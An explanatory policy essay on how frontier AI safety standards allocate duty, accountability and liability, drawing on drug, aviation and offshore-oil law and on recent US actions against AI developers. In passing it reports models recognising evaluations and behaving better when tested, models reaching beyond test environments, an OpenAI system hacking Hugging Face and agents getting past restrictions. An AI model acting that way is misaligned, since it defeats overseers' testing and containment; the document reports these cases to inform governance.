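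FDA approval did not protect the drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery, gangrene set in and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. A jury awarded her about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. The statute on prescription drugs, unlike the one for medical devices, had no preemption clause. FDA rules also let Wyeth strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and there was no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The Court reasoned that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label at all times because it knows more about its drugs than an agency that monitors thousands of them.

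Wyeth had also relied on a 2006 statement in which the FDA asserted that its approvals preempted lawsuits like Levine's. The Court gave the statement no weight, partly because the agency had issued it without giving the states or other interested parties a chance to comment.

The federal framework probably doesn't give frontier developers a preemption defence, because a voluntary review creates no federal requirement for a state claim to conflict with. The executive order's refusal to create a licence looks more like the Coast Guard's decision about propeller guards than like the plan for airbags. But Ropes & Gray points out that a December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and that in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard to Congress. If Congress made the review compulsory and copied the preemption clause from the medical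 device statute, it could end most injury claims over reviewed models, even though, as far as outsiders know, a model can't fail the review.

### The European presumption of conformity

In the European Union, a standard mainly affects a company's position with regulators. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. Regulators can still act against a company that followed the standard, but they need evidence that its product falls short.

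The presumption gives much less protection against claims by people who suffer a loss. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued a supplier over stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. A harmonised standard covered the stone, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of adequate quality under a contract.

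The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. Breaking a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product was defective. Complying is not a general defence, though a manufacturer can escape liability if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. A European developer that follows a standard would therefore find it easier to satisfy its regulator but could still owe a patient compensation, which American preemption of the kind in *Riegel* might rule out.

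### A reviewed model and a hospital

Suppose a developer submits a new model for the federal review. Officials test it in secret and raise no objection, and the developer releases it. Two months later an attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and shuts the network down. The hospital turns ambulances away for four days, and a stroke patient suffers brain damage on the longer journey to another hospital.

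Several parties had a duty to prevent this. The attacker had a duty not to break in, and the June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for such crimes, as Ropes & Gray notes. The hospital had to protect its network. The developer had to take reasonable care in building, testing and releasing the model, though its lawyers would deny that this duty extended to strangers whom a user deliberately harmed. Courts are often reluctant to blame a company for someone else's crime, but less so if the company could have foreseen it. The review could therefore work against the developer, because an official finding that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks would help prove that the developer knew of the danger. The order gave the officials no power to stop the release.

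The developer has already explained itself to the government, but the hospital and the patient had no part in that exchange. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, add some duties to disclose. The patient would probably learn more by suing, because each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. But the government could still use the state secrets privilege to withhold classified test results. A jury might then hear that the model had been through a federal review but not what the review tested, unless the judge excluded any mention of the review.

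The attacker ought to pay, but may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. The hospital may owe the patient something if its security was poor. The developer would have to pay if the patient proved that a careful company would have tested further, added safeguards or delayed the release, and that this would have prevented the injury. Proving that it would have prevented the injury is difficult, because the attacker might have managed just as well with a competitor's model. The hospital could find it even harder to recover its lost income, since courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

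The patient probably couldn't recover anything from the federal government, because federal law shields it from claims over officials' policy judgements. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a polio vaccine to proceed because officials had allegedly ignored specific, binding rules for approving it. Officials whose review has no failing grade have few such rules to break. If that review also released the developer from liability, the patient might be able to sue only the hospital.

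The answers would change with the standard. The first two rows of this table each differ from the secret, voluntary review in one feature, while a preemptive standard would also have to be mandatory.

| Standard | Who had the duty | Who must explain, and to whom | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The same people, but outsiders can see what the standard asked of the developer | The developer, with the patient, hospital and independent experts better able to question it | The same people, with a jury better able to judge how much the review was worth |
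| Mandatory | The developer, with an agency able to enforce the duty before anyone gets hurt | The developer, to the agency, and to the public only if the law requires it | A developer that skipped the review would probably lose. One that complied would have good evidence of care, and in some states a presumption in its favour |
| Preemptive | The developer, but perhaps only as far as the federal standard goes | The developer, almost entirely to the agency | A developer that broke the standard could face federal penalties. One that complied would probably owe the patient nothing |

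Publication alone wouldn't compensate anyone, and a secret standard could leave the developer fully liable. Of the three changes, only preemption would take away central responsibility, because government approval would then discharge much of the developer's duty and liability to the patient. The patient might not even be able to sue the developer for deceiving the reviewers. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked such a claim about a medical device because policing fraud against the FDA was the FDA's job.

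### How existing law reaches developers now

Regulators and private plaintiffs are mostly using consumer protection and tort law that long predates frontier models, and it's still uncertain how well some of it fits. For example, a company is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, but lawyers disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app go forward. Other courts don't have to follow this early ruling.

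Courts can also act before an injury happens. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to protect her from an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May. The order required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, but it imposed a legal duty on a developer at the request of someone allegedly harmed by one of its users. The patient in the hospital example is in roughly the same position.

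The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer.

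The request for marketing materials suggests one way voluntary promises can gain legal force. The FTC can treat a claim about safety as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. A developer that publicly promised to test its models and then did not could face an FTC case, even though no law required the test. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

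On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) mentions no charges against either company, and none appear to have followed by early December. The FTC has also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, but hasn't named them. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

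The subpoenas are some evidence that cooperating with one part of the government does not free a developer from its responsibility to another. Both companies already had testing agreements with the government's AI testing centre. But Anthropic expects to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny, which isn't an unreasonable fear given its earlier disputes with the administration. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that all AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. It's unclear what would happen to a company that didn't.

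Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims that include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking damages, court orders against the company and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the Florida Attorney General, Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which they opened after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

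OpenAI first tried to move the civil case to federal court, arguing that the suit raised questions of federal law because it referred to the federal statute on children's online privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida replied that all its claims rested on state law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

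On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. The most ambitious request is that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting the product's safety and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, the state cites attempted hacks of US government websites and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past restrictions. It also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

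OpenAI's spokesperson told Walker and Lotz (*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026) that the company wanted policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to the request about new models. If the judge granted that request, a single county court would in effect set a safety standard for one of the world's leading developers, on evidence from only two parties. The court would at least have to do this in public, and OpenAI could appeal.

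The request also looks hard to win. Florida judges normally grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win the case and faces harm that money can't repair. The parts about children and misleading claims fit a consumer protection statute fairly well, but stopping the development of new models is further from the statute's usual purpose, since consumers can't buy a model that is still in training. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated by late September were not known to have caused real-world harm. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

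Other states are focusing on what OpenAI tells its users. Curi reports that a group of attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, the same day as the FTC's subpoenas, alleging that it misled people, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

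## How the form of a standard moves responsibility

A judge who hears a case like Florida's has to decide after the event whether a developer did enough. A safety standard settles part of that question in advance, and its form affects who decides. If an agency lists the safeguards that every developer must use, officials do much of the judging, whereas if it only asks developers for a safety plan, most of the judging stays with the developers.

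### Four forms of standard

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), sorted rules by the stage of a company's work they apply to. A rule can control what the company does (prescriptive), what results it gets (performance-based) or how it plans (management-based). A management-based standard requires a company to analyse its risks and to write and follow its own plan, but lets it choose the technical means. A government can also require companies to get its approval for each product before selling it.

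The table applies these forms to a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The example rules are made up.

| Form | Example rule | Who must know what | Who decides that the model is safe enough | How a company can comply without being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "Filter every request for working attack code." | The agency must know which safeguards work. | The agency, for all models at once | Install the listed safeguards and ignore a danger that the list leaves out |
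| Performance-based | "The model may complete no more than 5 of the 40 intrusion tasks." | The agency must have a test that tracks real danger. | The agency, when it picks the pass mark | Build a model that does badly on the test and well elsewhere |
| Management-based | "Work out how your model could help an attacker, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan." | The developer must understand its own risks, and someone must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. | The developer, unless an agency can reject the plan | Write an undemanding plan and follow it |
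| Government approval | "Do not release the model without the agency's certificate." | The agency must know the model almost as well as the developer does. | The agency, one model at a time | Leave out something that the reviewers won't find for themselves |

Companies in other industries have complied in most of these ways. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it carried more lifeboats than British law required, but they had room for only about half the people on board. The law set the number of boats by tonnage, and its top category dated from a time when ships were much smaller. A century later, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

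An AI developer might get misleadingly good test results, as Volkswagen did, without trying to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that frontier models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too favourable even if the developer is honest.

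Coglianese and Lazer thought that management-based rules suit industries where companies differ too much for one technique to fit them all and where the government can't easily measure results. Results are certainly hard to measure for frontier models. The leading developers are fairly similar, but a list of required safeguards would still suit them poorly, because their methods change so quickly that it would probably be out of date within a year or two.

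Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning works. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in US states that did and did not require pollution-prevention plans, and found that the factories with plans cut their toxic releases more. The difference faded after about six years, perhaps because the companies had made the easy improvements by then.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night crew on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump that was missing its safety valve. The day shift had removed the valve for maintenance and put a loose metal cover over the opening, but the night crew did not know this. Gas escaped and exploded. The crew had earlier switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers working near the intakes, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping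 into shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He also worried that detailed rules encouraged operators to put compliance ahead of safety. The Department of Energy, which enforced the rules, also promoted oil production, and Cullen recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, take over enforcement.

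Regulations introduced in 1992 required the operator of every British platform to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulations also kept some fixed requirements, such as a refuge on each platform where the crew could survive a fire. The HSE expected the yearly chance of losing that refuge to be below one in 1,000.

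This form is management-based, but the HSE also has to accept the safety case before the platform can operate, and running a platform without an accepted case is a crime. The duty to prevent accidents is clearly the operator's, because it wrote the case and can't use an official list of equipment as an excuse. But the operator also has to convince a sceptical regulator that the case is good, and the regulator needs enough engineers to find flaws in it. Workers' safety representatives have a right to be consulted on the case, so some of the people most at risk take part too.

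No fire or explosion on a British platform has come close to that death toll since. The safety case isn't the only reason, because companies also spent heavily on valves, firewalls and other equipment after the disaster. An accepted case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found safety equipment in poor condition on many.

A safety case is useful only if its writers and readers are willing to conclude that the system is unsafe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the company had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it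 had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

A safety case is also harder for an AI developer to make than for an oil company. An oil company can use decades of records to estimate how often valves leak, and the physics of burning gas doesn't change when the company upgrades its pumps. An AI developer has few comparable records for a new model, and evidence from last year's model may not apply.

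### Boeing's delegated certification

Even under government approval, which looks like the strictest form, an agency that can't do all the work itself may hand some of it back to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new type of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. In 2009 it allowed Boeing to select and manage those employees itself. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

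According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 the company was handling 79 of 91.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing originally limited each movement of the tail's stabiliser to 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight testing. Some FAA test pilots knew about the increase, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

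In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the crews could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond to an unexpected activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

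Boeing could therefore get a certificate for a dangerous aircraft, and the certificate then helped it deflect questions. When journalists asked about MCAS after the second crash, the company replied that the FAA had considered the software and concluded that it met all the requirements. The FAA had relied largely on Boeing's analysis to reach that conclusion.

FAA approval did not free Boeing from liability. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and it later accepted sole liability for compensating the families of people who died in the Ethiopian crash. The arrangement mainly weakened responsibility for safety before anyone was harmed, because Boeing and the FAA could each believe that the other was checking.

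Delegation has a reasonable defence. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Under much the same system, US airlines also had an extremely good safety record in the decade before the crashes. The FAA's more specific failure was that nobody made sure its engineers heard about a large change to a dangerous part.

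Officials who review frontier models are in a weaker position than the FAA was. They have up to 30 days with each model, no power to withhold a certificate, and much less experience of how models fail. They also depend on the developer for much of what they know. If a developer made its model much more capable after the review, the officials might be as poorly informed as the engineers who thought MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees.

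### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a management-based standard. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
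- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

US law requires something similar for the accounts of listed companies. Managers run financial controls, an outside auditor checks them, and a committee of independent directors hears the results. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting rules, and a public board inspects the auditor. An auditor working under the Accord has no published rules to apply, and nobody inspects its work. It could truthfully report that a company's controls were working as intended, even if the company had designed them to do very little.

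The verb "should" also weakens the text. Technical standards normally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and ISO's drafting rules make this distinction explicit. Mascellino notes that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law. A company that never hired an outside auditor would therefore be breaking a promise, but its lawyers could argue that the text only recommended hiring one.

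The Accord has no penalty and does not require a company to publish its controls or its auditor's findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse models, but left out the FTC, the agency best placed to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

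Under the Accord, a developer answers to its own directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect those duties. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, and in 2021 a judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. If a developer's board committee received a damning audit and did nothing, shareholders would have good evidence for a similar claim. But in the Boeing case the settlement money went to the company, because the law treated it as the victim of its directors' neglect, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

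The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. This may be the most important part of the text, because the Accord leaves almost every technical question open. Someone will have to decide, for example, how an auditor should test whether a model can break out of its test environment. The six signatories would not count as a consensus body under the federal government's definition, because nobody else has a right to attend and a single interest dominates. According to Mascellino, the Accord also says that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations. Legislators might then start from a text that six companies had worked out in private.

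The signatories present the Accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a first step the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Google's Sundar Pichai said the president had asked the industry to step up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

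The companies have a good argument. They know their models best, and they can put controls in place within weeks, while Congress has been deadlocked on AI for years. The Accord also covers training, when a review shortly before release would come too late. This matters because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino connects those disclosures to the Accord's language on unintended hacking. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

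Critics doubt that companies competing this hard will restrain themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* had argued for more than voluntary measures even before the signing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm. Duball reports that on the day of the signing, the New York Times described emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing. They did so months before one of OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Staff had raised concerns about security. An internal control team like the one the Accord recommends would presumably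 have heard the same concerns, and it's not obvious that the executives would have listened to it.

Others suspect that the companies want more than safety. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) relays warnings that the safety push will sideline American companies that favour open-source models. The Accord is weak evidence for this, because it imposes nothing on companies that did not sign, and Meta and Nvidia have both released open models. The promised meetings are a stronger reason for the worry, because a group of large companies could agree on best practices, such as logging every user, that suit models running on their own servers but that an open developer cannot follow.

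*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the government, rather than the companies, defines what is dangerous. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and other agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors already do at large banks and nuclear plants. The plan combines prescriptive rules with permanent inspection, so it would need many officials who understand frontier models. If the government adopted the plan without hiring them, the result might resemble the Boeing case.

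### Laws that make developers follow their own plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act take a middle course. They let developers write their own safety plans, but require them to publish the plans and penalise any developer that breaks its plan. After passing the RAISE Act, New York amended it to follow California's approach closely.

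| | The Accord | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main targets | The six signatories | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Safety plan | Companies should have controls, but need not publish them | Developers must publish a plan and follow it | Developers must publish a plan and follow it |
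| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Companies should have one | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Publishing a safety plan changes who can hold the developer to account. Under SB 53, the plan has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do about such a risk, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. If the developer makes a significant change to the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so competitors, journalists and academics can compare the two versions. The developer must also send the state regular summaries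 of the risks from models it uses internally, which the federal framework seems mostly to leave out.

SB 53 still leaves the developer to decide what level of safety is enough. A developer can set its danger threshold high, or reserve the right to lower its safeguards. The plan OpenAI published in 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. The law also gives companies an incentive to avoid detailed promises, because these give the state more grounds for a penalty than vague ones do.

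The wording of these plans has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's plan required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, a company that writes its own rule has an advantage in explaining what the rule meant.

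The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin to apply, and the largest developers earn many times that revenue. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have given the state a say in whether a model was safe enough, by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

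California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attack that shuts down one hospital's network and injures one stroke patient would fall far below this threshold, so a plan that ignored such attacks could still satisfy the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and the money would not go to the patient.

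SB 53 may nevertheless help private plaintiffs indirectly. Duball explains that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident alleges a breach of California's computer fraud law and draws on SB 53 to argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. A published plan could also help plaintiffs in other lawsuits, since a jury may think poorly of a company that failed to do what it had said was necessary.

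According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One such choice is how closely officials check whether a developer is following its safety plan.

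### External audits as a test of self-written plans

A published plan lets outsiders judge what a developer promises, but they usually can't see what the developer does. Suppose a plan requires the developer to run 40 intrusion tasks on every new model. Any reader can object that 40 is too few, but only someone with access to the developer's records can find out whether staff ran all 40 or stopped at 25 because the release date was close.

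Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. They think transparency alone can't justify trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They add that outside assessors currently get access through individual contracts, and that the developer can heavily influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor may publish.

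Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the third or fourth level.

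These levels make it clearer how little the Accord specifies. Under the Accord, an independent external evaluator might be one that spent a week testing a finished model through its public interface, or one that interviewed staff, read internal risk assessments and examined how the company allocated its computing power. The two reports would deserve very different amounts of trust, but a reader can't tell from the Accord which kind a company has commissioned.

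Independence is the other main difficulty, because the company normally pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, with the government giving final approval to the standards. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. They still seem largely right about the problem, and the Nimrod review shows how easily a formally independent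 adviser can fail to check anything.

OpenAI has recently given outsiders something more specific to check. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

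Reviewing a model before staff use it improves on a single check before release, since the September incident involved a research model. An auditor could also easily test the 35-second claim by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. But OpenAI's safety cases do not require a regulator's acceptance, a requirement that gave the offshore ones much of their force. The company that wants to release the model can therefore also decide that the argument for releasing it is good enough.

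An auditor examining such a case would need to talk to the people who did the work, and a dispute at OpenAI has made this more difficult. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

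The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. The company's position is defensible in principle, because some of its information would help a thief or an attacker, and it can't let every employee decide alone what to send to another organisation. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest that auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could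 lose them their jobs, they'll probably say as little as possible, and the evaluator will learn mainly what managers want it to know. That would be a serious problem even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

Existing law does little to protect employees who speak to outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. An audit contract could fill this gap by naming the staff who may speak freely to the auditor, stating what they may share, and forbidding the company to punish them for sharing it.

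## What participation is, and what comment periods achieve

Auditors and judges usually examine a developer's conduct after someone else has written the standard. Outsiders who think a standard requires the wrong test have to object while it is still a draft. Agencies have many ways of hearing from them, some of which are nearly worthless.

Suppose an agency drafts a cyberattack test with 40 intrusion tasks, and a university researcher discovers that solutions to 12 of them have been online for years. A model that completed those 12 might only have remembered the answers. The researcher can participate in a useful sense if the process passes four tests:

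- Outsiders can see the draft. Nobody can find the 12 bad tasks without the tasks themselves or a detailed description of them.
- They can supply evidence. The agency tells people where to send it and gives them long enough to collect it.
- They receive a reasoned answer. The agency either replaces the tasks or explains why it is keeping them.
- They can change the result. The evidence arrives before the agency has committed itself.

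The last test is the hardest for outsiders to check, because an agency that rejects every comment may have received only bad ones. If the agency explains its reasons, other people can judge whether the comments were bad.

### Why agencies ask outsiders

Participation has several purposes, and they call for different people. If the aim is to find errors, five good engineers under a confidentiality agreement might do better than 10,000 members of the public. But those engineers can't represent the patients who would suffer if a model helped someone attack their hospital. Rossi and Stack (2023) argue that representation should be one of the basic values of administrative law, alongside notice, transparency and reason-giving.

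Participation can also help an agency resist capture, if some participants want a stricter rule than the companies do and know enough to notice a weak one. And people may accept a rule they argued against if they think the agency listened. An agency can exploit this by holding a consultation after it has made up its mind.

Large developers see the training runs, the failed safeguards and the incidents that never become public, and an agency can't write a sensible test without some of that knowledge. These developers also gain the most from a test that is easy for them or too expensive for their rivals. Small developers can tell an agency what a rule would cost a company with 20 employees, or whether the rule makes sense for a model that people download and run themselves.

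Academics often know whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces by gender. It misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, a difference that an overall accuracy score would hide. Nonprofits hear from people after something has gone wrong, and some of them read company documents closely, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety plan. Both groups have their own interests, since a university lab may depend on a developer's money and a campaign group may depend on publicity.

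### How notice and comment works

The nearest thing to a general right of participation in US regulation is section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. When an agency wants to issue a binding regulation, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These drafts used to be short and vague, according to Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, but are now often complete policy documents that set out the agency's legal authority, reasoning and evidence.
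2. Anyone may send written comments before a deadline.
3. The agency considers the comments and decides what to change. If the new version is one that nobody could have expected from the draft, the agency may have to start again.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, explains it and answers the significant comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
5. A person or company that the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down as arbitrary. The court mostly looks at the record the agency had when it decided.

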